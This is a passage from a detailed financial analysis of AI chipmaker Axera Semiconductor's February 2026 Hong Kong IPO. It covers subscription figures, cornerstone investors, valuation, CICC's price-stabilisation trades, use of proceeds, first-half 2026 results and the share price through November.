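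The argument about accurate pricing is weaker for Axera, because the price was already fixed when most institutions placed their orders. Mechanism B had the more practical use of leaving room for cornerstones. At least 40% of an offering must initially go to institutions that aren't cornerstones, so a company that gives the public 10% can promise cornerstones up to 50%, and Axera promised them 48.76%.

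### 104.82, 103.82 or 74.4 times?

Applicants ordered 104.82 shares for every share available to the public. The Bamboo Works' *AI SoC chipmaker Axera flatlines in Hong Kong trading debut* describes the offer as 103.82 times oversubscribed, which counts only the orders in excess of the shares available. The listing announcement carried by ACN Newswire calls the offer "oversubscribed by approximately 104.82 times", which is wrong because that figure counts all orders.

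The 74.4 times that Qi reports comes from an earlier count. The public's shares were worth HK$295.9 million at the offer price, so the final orders were worth about HK$31.0 billion:

104.82 × HK$295.9 million = HK$31.0 billion

Qi's total is HK$22.34 billion, or 75.5 times the shares available. Subtracting one gives 74.5, close to the published number. Hong Kong media usually compile such totals before applications close, using brokers' reports of loans to applicants. Qi's total probably came from such reports, so it would have missed the last orders.

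Institutions ordered about HK$18.1 billion of shares, 6.8 times the amount set aside for them. If that count includes the cornerstone investors, who had agreed in advance how much they would buy, the other institutions ordered almost 14 times the shares left for them.

Finet still called demand relatively flat, which it was by the standards of the time. Oversubscription had grown so much by 2025 that some respondents to HKEX's consultation wanted to reserve the highest clawback for offerings where the public ordered at least 1,000 times the available shares.

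### The odds of getting one lot

The public offer drew 85,091 valid applications, about 40,330 of which received shares. Applicants for the minimum of one lot (100 shares) had an 18% chance of getting it.

A one-lot applicant's chance of getting shares depends on how the company divides them, as well as on the subscription multiple. If Axera had filled every order in the same proportion, each applicant would have received 1/104.82 of the shares requested, and a one-lot applicant's chance would have been less than 1%. But companies normally favour small orders so that more people end up with shares.

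Axera could have spread the shares among more people. It had 104,916 lots for the public, enough to give one to every applicant, but Hong Kong's rules divide the public's shares into two equal pools, one for orders of up to HK$5 million and one for larger orders. That left about 52,458 lots for the smaller orders. If Axera had limited those applicants to one lot each, at least 62% of them would have got one. The actual chance for a one-lot applicant was lower because people who ordered more had better odds, and some of them received several lots. Successful applicants across both pools got an average of 260 shares, worth about HK$7,300.

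According to etnet (2026), an applicant had to order 50 lots to be certain of receiving one. Applicants paid HK$142,422, including fees, for an order of that size and got nearly all of it back. About nine in 50 applicants who ordered a single lot received it.

These allotment rules help explain why the subscription multiples are so high. If each of the 85,091 applicants had wanted just one lot but ordered 50 to make sure of getting it, the public offer would have been 41 times subscribed, even though they wanted only 81% of its shares.

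Borrowing makes oversized orders affordable. If a broker lends 90% of the money, an applicant can order 50 lots with a deposit of about HK$14,200. The applicant pays interest for only a few days and repays the loan with the refund. HKEX acknowledges that subscription multiples have become inflated, and lists brokers' lending practices among the factors that affect them. The average application to Axera was for about HK$364,000 of shares. Most applicants can't have expected to receive nearly that much, and many may not have had the money.

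The figure of 104.82 times therefore greatly overstates public demand. Many people applied for a small allotment at HK$28.20, mostly in the hope of a quick profit, but the figure is little guide to how many would have bought a large holding at that price and kept it.

### The cornerstone investors

Sixteen cornerstone investors bought about 51.2 million shares for HK$1,443 million, an average of HK$90 million each. The figure of 5.12 million shares in a research note by Wang is a misprint, since it would put the price at about HK$280 a share.

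Cornerstone investors pay the same price as everyone else, but the company promises them a set amount of shares, so they don't have to compete with other institutions. In return, they agree not to sell for six months, and the prospectus names them, which may encourage others to apply.

Several of Axera's cornerstones had reasons to buy besides the price:

| Investor | Main business | Link to Axera |
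|---|---|---|
| OmniVision, through Will Semiconductor | Image sensors | Co-owner of an Axera subsidiary; its founder had already backed Axera |
| Desay SV | Cockpit and driver-assistance computers for cars | Potential buyer of Axera's car chips |
| Joyson Electronics | Car safety systems and electronics | Potential buyer of Axera's car chips; also based in Ningbo |
| Youngor, through Xin Ma Apparel | Clothing and investment | Also based in Ningbo |
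| NGS Super | Australian pension fund | No known business link |

OmniVision has the closest connection to Axera. It sells to many of the same camera makers, and it joined Axera in setting up Chongqing Chuangyuan about two months before the offering.

Desay SV and Joyson could be more valuable to Axera as customers than as shareholders. Carmakers often buy complete driver-assistance computers from suppliers like these, and the suppliers help choose the chips. It isn't clear how much either company was already buying from Axera. Owning shares gives them only a small reason to favour Axera, because a poor choice of chip could cost them far more than they would gain on the shares.

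Kirkland & Ellis describe the 16 as "cornerstone and industrial investors". The rest include investment firms such as Mingshan Capital, JSC International Investment Fund and Factorial Fund. In its listing announcement, Axera presents the cornerstones' support as proof that the market recognised its business model. NGS Super's purchase is better evidence for that than OmniVision's, because a pension fund has little to gain except from the shares themselves, while OmniVision may have been willing to pay a little too much to help a partner raise money.

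### What could trade on the first day

The cornerstones could not sell until August 2026. HKEX had considered letting cornerstones sell in stages, but kept the single six-month lock-up because respondents to its consultation couldn't agree on a change.

The earlier shareholders have to wait twice as long, because Chinese company law bars the transfer of shares issued before a public offering until one year after the listing. The rule covers all 482.8 million existing shares, including those held by Qiu, the employee partnerships and the venture capital funds. These shares became tradable in principle when they were converted into H shares on 10 February, but their owners can't sell them before February 2027.

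| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Could sell from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 10.5 million | 1.8% | 10 February 2026 |
| Institutions other than cornerstones | 43.3 million | 7.4% | 10 February 2026 |
| Cornerstone investors | 51.2 million | 8.7% | August 2026 |
| Earlier shareholders | 482.8 million | 82.1% | February 2027 |

Not counting any extra shares the underwriters had placed, about 53.8 million shares could therefore trade on the first day. They made up 9.1% of the company and were worth HK$1.52 billion at the offer price.

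To ensure a working market, HKEX requires a company's freely tradable shares either to make up at least 10% of the company and be worth at least HK$50 million, or to be worth at least HK$600 million. Axera's made up less than 10% of the company but were worth well over HK$600 million.

With so few shares in circulation, modest buying or selling can move the price sharply. A fall of HK$1 takes HK$588 million off Axera's market value, even if only a few million dollars' worth of shares change hands. Buyers in February also knew that the supply would grow. The end of the cornerstones' lock-up would almost double the number of tradable shares, and the end of the earlier shareholders' lock-up would multiply it more than fivefold.

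### How expensive was HK$28.20?

At the offer price, Axera was worth HK$16.57 billion, or about RMB14.75 billion at the January 2026 exchange rate.

Wang calculates that this was about 40% more than the valuation in the last private round. That comparison overstates the increase in price, because the new valuation includes the shares sold in the offering and the cash they brought in. The private round's valuation of RMB10.6 billion matches the 482.8 million existing shares at RMB22.02 each, so those shares are the right basis for comparison. Buyers in the offering paid HK$28.20 per share, or about RMB25.10, which was 14% more than private investors had paid some nine months earlier.

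The private investors also had redemption rights, which buyers in the offering did not get, but most of those buyers could sell whenever they liked. A 14% premium seems modest for shares that had just become tradable, provided the private price was reasonable.

Comparing the price with revenue gives a less favourable picture. Investors often value a company by its profits, but Axera had none, so brokers divided its market value by its sales:

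RMB14.75 billion ÷ RMB472.9 million = 31.2 times 2024 revenue

Wang gets the same result. Yang (杨, 2026), in *IPO 申购指南 爱芯元智（0600.HK）*, gives 29.6 times, which would require a noticeably weaker Hong Kong dollar than in January.

Wang also puts the price at about 40 times 2025 revenue, but this is too high because it extends the monthly average from the first nine months through the last quarter. The last quarter had brought in 46% of revenue in 2024, so investors had good reason to expect another strong finish. A fairer measure uses the latest twelve months of sales available to them. Axera's revenue from October 2024 to September 2025 was about RMB488 million, which puts the price at 30.2 times sales.

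The next table compares this with other Chinese chip designers. The multiples for the first three rivals come from Wang's note of 2 February, and those for the last two come from Yang, at their closing prices on 29 January.

| Company | Main products | Market value divided by annual sales |
|---|---|---|
| Fullhan | Camera chips | 7.2 |
| SigmaStar | Camera chips | 10.8 |
| Rockchip | Chips for consumer and industrial devices | 19.6 |
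| Axera, at the offer price | Mostly camera chips | 30.2 |
| Horizon Robotics | Driving chips | 47.8 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | GPUs for data centres | 74.7 |

The last two multiples use 2024 revenue, and the others use the latest twelve months.

Axera looks cheap or expensive depending on which of these companies it resembles. Fullhan and SigmaStar, its closest rivals in cameras, were profitable and appear to have been much larger in that market, yet investors paid at most about a third as much for each yuan of their sales. At SigmaStar's multiple, an Axera share would have been worth about HK$10. The companies with higher multiples make driving chips and data-centre GPUs, and investors expected both markets to grow much faster.

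About 90% of Axera's revenue in those twelve months came from camera chips. At SigmaStar's multiple, that part of the business would be worth RMB4.7 billion. The offering brought in RMB2.5 billion of cash after costs. Subtracting both from the company's value leaves roughly RMB7.5 billion for car and edge AI chips, which had combined sales of only RMB49 million. Buyers therefore paid about 150 times sales for them, twice even Iluvatar's multiple.

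Such a price could still prove reasonable if sales grow quickly enough. Combined revenue from car and edge chips had more than tripled in the first nine months of 2025. If it tripled twice more, it would reach about RMB440 million, and the multiple would fall to 17. But these sales were growing from a very small base, the chips' selling prices were falling, and the more advanced car chips had no announced production orders.

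The brokers were also wary. Wang advised clients to subscribe cautiously and gave the offering a score of 5.1, citing its valuation, business outlook, competition and the level of interest in new listings. Yang gave Guoyuan's clients the same advice because it wasn't clear when Axera would make a profit. Yang's note understates the 2024 loss, putting it at RMB228.6 million, about a quarter of the RMB904.2 million in Axera's accounts. Guoyuan was taking applications from its clients until 4 February, so advising caution went against its interest in handling more orders.

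## What happened in the first month of trading?

Axera's shares closed their first day, 10 February 2026, at the offer price of HK$28.20. In the first month they traded between HK$22.10 and HK$36.90. Throughout that month the investment bank CICC, one of the offering's sponsors, had permission to buy shares to support the price, and it bought 17.8 million.

### A close at exactly the offer price

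The shares opened flat and rose above HK$29 during the morning. Finet calculated that at HK$28.90, an investor allotted a single lot was up HK$70 before fees. Lee reported in The Bamboo Works that the price was HK$28.48 at the midday break. The shares lost the rest of their gain by the close.

Qi supported the view that investors had turned to profitable industry leaders by quoting Kenny Ng Lai-yin, a strategist at Everbright Securities International, who said the market was favouring "firms with a stable outlook". But by 23 February Axera's shares had traded 31% above the offer price, even though the company was no closer to making a profit.

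Ng's explanation also doesn't account for the price stopping at HK$28.20 rather than, say, HK$27.90, but support buying might. CICC could pay at most HK$28.20. If it placed an order for a million shares at that price, the market price couldn't fall further until other investors had sold it them all. On a day with many sellers, the last trade would then be at exactly HK$28.20.

The close doesn't prove this, because investors often place their own orders at the offer price. In July, Nexchip also ended its first day of trading unchanged after opening 11.5% higher, Bamboo Works reported.

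On 8 March, Axera Semiconductor published CICC's trades only as totals for the whole period. CICC had to record the price, quantity, date and time of every trade in a register, which the public can't see. Hong Kong's *Securities and Futures (Price Stabilizing) Rules* (2002) let the SFC, the market regulator, inspect the register at any time and gave Axera three months to ask for those details.

The totals show that CICC started buying early. By 23 February, it had sold 3.2 million shares in the market at HK$32.70 or more, and it had almost certainly bought them first, for no more than HK$28.20 each. There had been only seven trading days by then because of the Lunar New Year holiday. CICC may well have bought on the first day, but it could have made all these purchases later that week.

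### How a bank supports a share price

Buying shares to hold up their price could normally count as market manipulation. Hong Kong has exempted such buying since April 2003, if the bank follows the rules and the company is selling at least HK$100 million of shares to the public for cash. Before that, banks relied on official policy statements that permitted "genuine purchases" to cover shares they had oversold, according to the law firm Charltons' summary, *Stabilisation under the Securities and Futures Price Stabilising Rules*.

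The method depends on selling more shares than the company is issuing. Suppose a company offers 100 shares at HK$10:

1. The banks sell 115 shares. Some buyers agree to receive theirs a few weeks late, so the banks can deliver the 100 real shares to everyone else.
2. The banks now owe 15 shares and, if everyone has paid, hold HK$150 for them.
3. Within about a month, the banks get the 15 shares either from the market or from the company, through the over-allotment option, which covers up to 15% more shares at the offer price.

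What the banks do depends on the share price:

| | Price falls to HK$9 | Price rises to HK$12 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the 15 shares | Market | Company |
| Cost to the banks | HK$135 | HK$150 |
| Banks' gain | HK$15 | Nothing |
| Company's total from the offering | HK$1,000 | HK$1,150 |

The banks' purchases add demand when the price falls, and if it rises, the option protects the banks from having to pay HK$180 for shares they had sold for HK$150.

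Banks in Hong Kong, unlike those in the United States and Italy, may not oversell by more than the option covers, according to Xu and Ahmad's *Will Negative Textual Tone of Initial Public Offering (IPO) Prospectus Affect Price Stabilisation?* (2025). Axera's banks used the full allowance, overselling by 15,737,200 shares, which is 15% of the offering rounded down to whole lots.

In many offerings the stabilising manager borrows shares from a founder or another large holder to deliver to the extra buyers. Axera's earlier shareholders couldn't transfer their shares for a year, which is probably why the banks asked some buyers to wait for their shares instead. Axera doesn't name those buyers. The cornerstone investors are the most likely candidates, since their six-month lock-up meant they lost little by waiting.

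The rules also bar the bank from paying more than the offer price when it buys shares to support the market. After its first such purchase, it can't pay more than it paid then unless other investors have traded at a higher price. If CICC's first purchase had been at HK$27.50, for example, it could not have bid HK$27.80 until somebody else had traded at HK$27.80 or above. This prevents a bank from starting a recovery by repeatedly raising its own bid. The limits don't apply when it takes new shares from the company or resells shares it has bought.

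Price support must end by the 30th day after applications close or trading begins, whichever comes first. Applications for Axera's shares closed on 5 February, so CICC had until Saturday 7 March. That gave it 16 trading days on which it could buy shares, though it had no duty to do so.

### CICC's trades

The banks sold shares both in the offering and in the market, and they had to obtain the same number from somewhere:

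| | Number of shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold in the offering | 15,737,200 | HK$28.20 |
| Sold in the market | 3,203,600 | HK$32.70 to HK$36.90 |
| **Total sold** | **18,940,800** | |
| Bought in the market | 17,764,700 | HK$22.10 to HK$28.20 |
| New shares from Axera | 1,176,100 | HK$28.20 |
| **Total obtained** | **18,940,800** | |

The totals match exactly. Another way to check them is to start with CICC's net purchases:

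17,764,700 − 3,203,600 = 14,561,100

The banks owed 15,737,200 shares, so they were still 1,176,100 short. They required Axera to issue exactly that number on 7 March.

CICC could have used the 3.2 million shares to reduce the number it owed. Instead, it sold them in the market at a profit and then had to find another 3.2 million to deliver. This carried almost no risk, because the option was large enough to cover all the shares CICC owed. If the price had stayed high, Axera would have had to supply the replacements at HK$28.20, although CICC had sold the original shares for at least HK$32.70.

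As it happened, the price came back down and CICC bought most of what it needed in the market. It never paid more than HK$28.20, so its minimum gain on the resold shares, before costs, was:

3,203,600 × (HK$32.70 − HK$28.20) = HK$14.4 million

The full gain was probably a good deal larger, because every share that CICC bought for less than HK$28.20 replaced one that the banks had sold for at least HK$28.20. If CICC had bought every share at HK$22.10 and made all its sales at HK$36.90, the gain would have been HK$136 million. Its average prices aren't public, so the true gain could be almost anywhere between the earlier figure and HK$136 million. For every HK$1 that its average purchase price was below HK$28.20, the gain rose by HK$17.8 million.

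Neither Axera's announcement nor the rules say who keeps this money. Underwriters usually do, and divide it under a private agreement.

Axera raised less money because its share price fell. It would have sold another HK$443.8 million of shares if the banks had used the whole option, but they used about 7.5% of it, which brought in HK$33.2 million before costs. The smaller sale also diluted the existing owners less.

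### From HK$36.90 to HK$22.10

Axera's shares traded between HK$22.10 and HK$36.90 from the listing to 4 March, according to Google Finance's *Axera Semiconductor Co Ltd*. CICC made its lowest purchase at the bottom of that range and its highest sale at the top.

This match helps to date the high and low. CICC made its last sale on 23 February, at HK$33.00, so the shares must have reached their high of HK$36.90 on or before that day. The low came before 4 March, when the shares traded between HK$27.10 and HK$29.48, and almost certainly after the first day, when all the reported prices were at or above HK$28.20. If the low came first, the price then rose 67% in less than two weeks; if the high came first, the price then fell 40% and had recovered most of the way to the offer price by 3 March, when it closed at HK$28.18.

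There is no reported cause for Axera's rise to 31% above the offer price or its fall to 22% below it. Technology shares were volatile around the time of CICC's last sale. On 23 February the Hang Seng TECH Index, which tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, gained 3.34% and chip shares did well, according to Wallstreetcn's *Hang Seng TECH surged over 3%, Meituan rose over 5%* (2026). On 20 February, the previous trading day, the index fell 2.91% and chip shares were weak, but the AI model developer Zhipu rose nearly 43%, Wallstreetcn reported. Enthusiasm for AI may have spread to Axera, but the index moved far too little to account for either of Axera's extremes.

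The small number of shares in circulation better explains the size of the swings. If the cornerstone investors were the buyers who agreed to wait before selling, about 69.5 million shares, or 12% of the company, could trade at first. CICC alone bought shares equal to a quarter of that number. The whole company was worth HK$21.7 billion at the share price's high and HK$13.0 billion at its low.

An investor who had won one lot could have sold it in the first month at a profit of HK$870 or a loss of HK$610, before fees, depending on when they sold. The shares closed at HK$27.32 on 4 March, and CICC made its last purchase at HK$28.20 on Friday 6 March.

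### Who gains from price support?

The SFC introduced the rules to make share offerings more attractive and draw companies to Hong Kong. It argued that price support would reduce short-term swings and bring the city into line with other international markets, according to the South China Morning Post's *SFC agrees to allow price-stabilising actions for 30 days on $100m offers*.

There is some evidence that price support makes trading cheaper. *Price stabilization in the market for new issues* (Hanley, Kumar and Seguin, 1993) examined 1,523 offerings on the American Nasdaq market between 1982 and 1987. Dealers there bought shares from investors and resold them at a slightly higher price, partly to cover the risk that the price would fall in the meantime. A bank that stands ready to buy near the offer price reduces that risk. The paper found that the gap between dealers' buying and selling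 prices was narrower when a share traded close to its offer price, where support was most likely. The benefit may be smaller in Hong Kong, where the exchange matches most investors' orders without a dealer.

Support may also be a cheap way to protect less informed investors. Well-informed investors avoid bad offerings, so people who apply for everything end up with more shares in the bad ones than in the good ones. A company can compensate them with a lower offer price, but that costs it money even if its shares do well, while support costs money only when the price falls. Xu and Ahmad cite earlier research that makes this argument, along with studies that found support reduced price falls after listing.

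CICC's purchases protected Axera's shareholders unevenly. Those who sold to it at HK$28.20 got their money back, apart from fees, while others sold to it for as little as HK$22.10. Its buying as the price fell may have prevented a deeper fall, but didn't keep the price near HK$28.20.

The bank's own incentives are part of the problem, because a stabilising manager that has oversold shares gains more by buying them back cheaply than by defending the offer price. But the bank also has reason to support the price, since investors may avoid its next offering if this one goes badly. Mazouz, Agyei-Ampomah and colleagues (2012) found in *Stabilization and the aftermarket prices of initial public offerings* that support was more common among reputable underwriters, which suggests that banks use it to protect their reputations. They also found that banks mostly gave support shortly after listing,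 when demand was weak and the market for new shares was cold.

A more serious objection is that support can hide the fact that the offer price was too high. Early holders can sell to the bank near that price, but people who buy in the market during the first month may pay more than the shares would fetch without support. If so, they bear the loss when it ends. They can't tell how much of the demand comes from the bank, because its purchases are disclosed only afterwards. Hong Kong requires every prospectus to warn that the price could fall once support stops.

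Xu and Ahmad report that studies by Hanley and colleagues and by Mazouz and colleagues both found significant price falls after the support period, as one would expect if support had been holding prices too high. But banks mainly support offerings with weak demand, and some of those shares would have done badly anyway. The falls are good evidence that the effect of support doesn't last, but weaker evidence that support misleads buyers.

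Xu and Ahmad's own study of 1,106 Hong Kong offerings from 2004 to 2021 doesn't resolve this. It found more stabilisation when the prospectus contained a higher proportion of negative words, but it adds market purchases and option shares together. Banks generally buy in the market after a price has fallen and use the option after it has risen, so the combined figure can't show whether riskier companies received more support.

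On 6 March, investors could still sell Axera shares to CICC for HK$28.20. From Monday 9 March they had to find other buyers.

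## What has happened to the money, the business and the share price since?

By 30 June 2026, less than five months after the listing, Axera had spent HK$683.7 million of the HK$2,843.7 million it kept from the offering, or 24%. In its interim results, Axera Semiconductor said it was still following the plan in the prospectus:

| Purpose | Part of net proceeds | Planned, HK$ million | Spent by 30 June, HK$ million | Part of plan spent |
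|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology platform and products | 60% | 1,706.2 | 494.1 | 29% |
| Research projects | 15% | 426.6 | 127.1 | 30% |
| Sales | 5% | 142.2 | 22.6 | 16% |
| Investments and acquisitions | 10% | 284.4 | 0 | 0% |
| Working capital and general purposes | 10% | 284.3 | 39.9 | 14% |
| Total | 100% | 2,843.7 | 683.7 | 24% |

A chip designer can easily keep to this plan, because almost any engineering cost fits one of the first two rows. Axera spent most of the money for research projects on trying out new technologies (HK$116.5 million), and only HK$10.6 million on equipment and other infrastructure.

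Axera expects to use the rest of the money by the end of 2030. If it kept spending at the pace of the first few months, the money would run out in September 2027.

### Where RMB1.4 billion went

The HK$683.7 million was worth about RMB600 million, but Axera used more than twice that much cash in the half-year. It started 2026 with RMB946.1 million in cash, deposits and financial investments, received RMB2,566.3 million from the offering and RMB107.7 million from extra bank loans, and had RMB2,177.4 million left on 30 June:

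946.1 + 2,566.3 + 107.7 − 2,177.4 = RMB1,442.7 million

That is 39% more than it used in the whole of 2025. The income statement and balance sheets give a second estimate, built up from the separate uses of cash:

| First half of 2026 | RMB million |
|---|---|
| Operating loss, without currency losses and costs that used no cash | 389.0 |
| Other net losses, mostly on US dollar deposits | 48.0 |
| Increase in inventory | 400.7 |
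| Increase in prepayments and other receivables | 390.7 |
| Equipment and intangible assets | 248.1 |
| Less interest received and other small items, net | −43.3 |
| Total | 1,433.2 |

The two estimates differ by less than 1%. More than half of the cash, RMB791.4 million, went into inventory and prepayments, although the prepayments figure also includes some money owed to Axera.

The currency loss arose because Axera kept much of the offering money in US dollars, which fell against the renminbi. Axera plans to spend those dollars on purchases priced in dollars, so it expects lower costs to make up for the loss.

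Axera more than doubled its inventory between the end of 2025 and June, from RMB328.5 million to RMB729.2 million. At the sales pace of the previous half-year, its stock would have lasted about six months at the end of 2025 and fifteen months in June. Foundries were short of capacity, so buying early made sense, and Axera credits "forward-looking capacity planning" for its steady deliveries in the first half. Cambricon, a much larger Chinese designer of AI chips, also bought early. Its prepayments rose 291% from a year earlier and its operating cash flow fell by about two thirds, according to the brokerage platform Webull.

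If Axera sold all its inventory at the first half's gross margin, it would bring in roughly RMB1 billion. But camera chips are cheap and rivals often release replacements, so a large inventory could lose value quickly if the shortage ended.

### How long will the rest last?

If Axera keeps using cash at the first half's rate, its RMB2,177.4 million will last about nine months, until the end of March 2027. If inventory and prepayments stop growing and nothing else changes, it will last about 20 months, until early 2028. The second estimate is more realistic, because Axera can't keep adding RMB400 million of inventory every half-year on sales of RMB400 million.

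Neither estimate allows for the RMB198.9 million of bank loans due within a year, which Axera may be able to renew, or for the RMB466.9 million that outside investors in its Chongqing subsidiary could demand back.

Most of Axera's remaining money comes from the offering. The unspent HK$2,160.0 million was worth about RMB1.87 billion, and Axera had only about RMB0.3 billion of other money, down from RMB946.1 million in December. It had used its older cash to cover much of its spending in the half-year. From July it had to rely mainly on the offering money, so it will probably spend that money faster than the first table suggests and use it up well before 2030.

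### A strong half-year after a weak one

Axera's revenue in the first half of 2026 was RMB402.3 million, up 181.8% from a year earlier. The Bamboo Works' *Axera's revenue jumps 182% in first half on strong AI demand* leads with this growth, but the first half of 2025 had been poor. Subtracting it from the full-year figures that Axera Semiconductor published gives the half-year in between:

| RMB million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
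|---|---|---|---|
| On-device products | 126.5 | about 340 | 341.0 |
| Edge AI products | 7.9 | 35.7 | 27.7 |
| Car chips | 8.3 | 39.9 | 29.1 |
| Total revenue, including other sales | 142.8 | 418.9 | 402.3 |
| Gross margin | 20.0% | 22.1% | 29.0% |
| Research and development | 285.4 | 311.0 | 516.4 |
| Adjusted loss | 319.2 | 315.3 | 540.0 |

In the twelve months to June 2026, Axera's revenue was RMB821.2 million, 46% more than in calendar 2025. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 4% lower than in the previous six months, but that comparison is less fair because Axera makes most of its sales late in the year. The last quarter brought in 52% of its 2025 revenue.

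Camera chips still brought in 85% of revenue and accounted for 83% of the growth. Cars and edge AI together made up 14.1% of revenue, up from 11.3% a year earlier, as Axera points out, but down from 16.4% in the whole of 2025. Both brought in less revenue than in the second half of that year. Some of the decline may be seasonal too, but the new businesses aren't yet replacing cameras as the main source of revenue.

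Nearly all the growth was in mainland China, where revenue tripled to RMB386.1 million. Revenue from elsewhere rose only 3%, to RMB16.2 million. These figures are based on where Axera delivers its chips, so they don't show how many ended up in cameras that its Chinese customers exported.

### Higher prices and a shortage of chips

Axera attributes the growth in camera chips to both higher sales and higher prices. Sales volume rose by more than 100% and revenue by 169.5%, so the average price of an on-device chip can't have risen by more than about 35%:

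2.695 ÷ 2 = 1.35

It may have risen much less. Axera doesn't say how much of the increase came from charging more for the same chip and how much from selling more of its better ones. Sales of its "Night Vision" chips more than tripled, so the mix of products must have accounted for some of the increase.

Other chipmakers were also raising prices. DIGITIMES's *晶片荒持續供不應求 致新吳錦川：將跟進PMIC同業漲價訊號* (2026) reports that the chairman of Global Mixed-mode Technology, a Taiwanese maker of power-management chips, said in June that more and more competitors had decided to raise prices and that his company would follow. Power-management chips are different from Axera's, but many come from the same kinds of factories, so the report supports Axera's account of the market.

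The gross margin is the best evidence of a real improvement. It rose by seven percentage points from the second half of 2025, so the weak start to that year can't explain the rise. Gross profit rose 26% from the previous half-year to RMB116.7 million, although revenue fell slightly. In 2025, Axera had been cutting its prices faster than its costs fell, but that had clearly changed.

Axera's statement that demand exceeded supply is harder to reconcile with its accounts. A company that can't meet demand usually has little inventory, but Axera's more than doubled. Customers worried about supply often pay in advance, but the advance payments on Axera's books fell from RMB11.8 million to RMB10.1 million. The market as a whole may have been short of chips while Axera, which had bought early, was not. Or much of the inventory may have been unfinished, or meant for the busier second half. The interim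 accounts don't separate finished chips from materials.

Customers owed Axera RMB142.3 million in June, less than in December, so the company doesn't seem to have increased its sales by giving them longer to pay.

### Research costs more than sales

Axera's loss for the half-year rose 22% to RMB688.0 million. That percentage understates the growth in Axera's spending, because the charge for early investors' redemption rights fell by RMB119.8 million once most of those rights ended with the listing. The operating loss, which excludes that charge, rose 71% to RMB639.1 million.

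Gross profit rose by RMB88.1 million, but research spending rose by RMB231.1 million, to 128% of revenue. Research costs other than staff, depreciation and amortisation grew from RMB31.3 million to RMB193.1 million, accounting for about 70% of the increase. These were probably mostly tape-outs and bought-in design work, since Axera finished several advanced chip designs in the period. Such costs are irregular, so research spending could fall for a while, but the staff and amortisation costs will be harder to cut.

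Gasgoo's *Axera H1 Revenue Up 182%, Edge AI and Smart Driving Surge* (2026) gives the loss as RMB582 million, which covers only the share borne by Axera's own shareholders. Outside owners of subsidiaries bore another RMB105.9 million, four times as much as a year earlier. Nearly all of this must come from Chongqing Chuangyuan, the company Axera set up with OmniVision, because Axera now owns almost all of Huatu. If so, Chongqing Chuangyuan lost roughly RMB165 million in six months, about a quarter of the group's total loss.

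### New cars and a new edge chip

Axera shipped about 420,000 car chips in the half-year for RMB29.1 million, or about RMB69 each. The 2025 average was RMB76, so this business was growing through higher sales volume rather than higher prices.

New Chinese safety rules help explain the volume. The government is making standards for automatic emergency braking and driver assistance compulsory, and carmakers need inexpensive chips to meet them. Axera won orders for 24 new car models in the first half and was working with 25 car brands by the end of June, seven of them foreign or joint ventures.

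In September the M57 also reached cars for the European Union. According to 中金在线's *港股异动丨多重利好叠加，爱芯元智(0600.HK)大涨超9%* (2026), the chip is part of a front camera unit from Aptiv, a large car-parts supplier, and a leading Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars has put the unit into mass production for a model it sells there. Axera formally launched its M9 series of advanced driving chips, including the M97, early the same month.

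According to the same article, Axera has shipped more than 1.6 million car chips in total. Earlier yearly figures add up to about 1.3 million by the end of June, so Axera may have shipped about 300,000 in the following two and a half months. That would be much faster than the 70,000 a month it shipped in the first half, though all these totals are rounded.

In October Axera launched the AX8860, a chip for local AI computers, at an industrial fair in Shanghai. According to 中金在线, it supports 128 GB of memory and reads it at 273 GB a second. That is about eight times as fast as M5Stack's AX8850 card. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer that BOCOM International names as a rival, has the same memory capacity and speed, but Nvidia rates it at about 1,000 TOPS, compared with 256 for Axera's chip. BOCOM expects the AX8860 to start bringing in revenue in 2027.

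The AX8860 scores 1,024 under US export rules, well below the main limits. But BOCOM says the chip is made with a 6-nanometre process, which is small enough for the US presumption against advanced chips to apply.

### Forecasts from the banks that sold the shares

BOCOM raised its target price for Axera to HK$37 in October and kept its "buy" rating. 中金在线's *交银国际：上调爱芯元智(00600)目标价至37港元 维持“买入”评级* (2026) gives BOCOM's forecasts. The gross profit in the last column is the product of the two columns before it.

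| | Revenue, RMB million | Gross margin | Gross profit, RMB million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 970 | 33.8% | 328 |
| 2027 | 1,950 | 39.9% | 778 |
| 2028 | 3,730 | 42.8% | 1,596 |

For 2026, Axera would need second-half revenue of about RMB568 million, which looks within reach after RMB418.9 million in the second half of 2025. It would also need a second-half gross margin of about 37%, eight percentage points higher than in the first half, which looks much harder.

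BOCOM expects positive EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) in 2027 and a profit in 2028. In the first half of 2026, research, sales and administration cost RMB719.5 million, or RMB1,439 million a year. At that rate, Axera would fall almost RMB400 million short of positive EBITDA in 2027. To meet BOCOM's forecast, Axera would have to double its revenue that year while cutting these costs by more than a quarter.

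BOCOM was one of the offering's three sponsors. Another, Guotai Junan Capital, belongs to the group behind Guotai Haitong. Guotai Haitong began covering Axera in June with an "overweight" rating, according to 中金在线's *国泰海通证券：首予爱芯元智(00600)“增持”评级 智能汽车打开增量空间* (2026). Banks often publish favourable research on companies they have brought to market. These two ratings aren't independent opinions, although the forecasts may still be right.

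Webull's *Analysts Expect Breakeven For Axera Semiconductor Co., LTD. (HKG:600) Before Long* (2026) also reports that analysts expect a loss in 2027 and a profit of RMB361 million in 2028. It doesn't name the analysts, who may include some from the same banks.

Even if the forecasts are right, Axera will probably need more money before it makes a profit. Its monthly return for October still shows 588,936,581 shares, as it had issued no new ones since March. In June the board asked shareholders for the usual permission to issue up to 20% more, according to a circular (Axera Semiconductor, 2026). Those 117.8 million shares would have raised HK$3.3 billion at the offer price, but would raise HK$1.7 billion at the price on 30 November, before the discount that buyers of new shares usually want.

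### The share price from March to November

Axera's shares closed at HK$28.20 on Friday 6 March, the last trading day on which CICC could support the price. They fell 12% the following Monday, according to Stock Analysis' *Axera Semiconductor Co., LTD. (HKG:0600)* (2026), and did not return to the offer price on any of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
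|---|---|---|
| 6 March, close | HK$28.20 | 0% |
| 9 March, close | HK$24.80 | −12% |
| 27 March, close | HK$20.14 | −29% |
| 23 June, morning | HK$15.61 | −45% |
| 13 July, close | HK$13.21 | −53% |
| Mid-August | about HK$14.60 | −48% |
| 16 September, morning | HK$18.93 | −33% |
| 9 November, afternoon | HK$16.44 | −42% |
| 30 November, morning | HK$14.59 | −48% |

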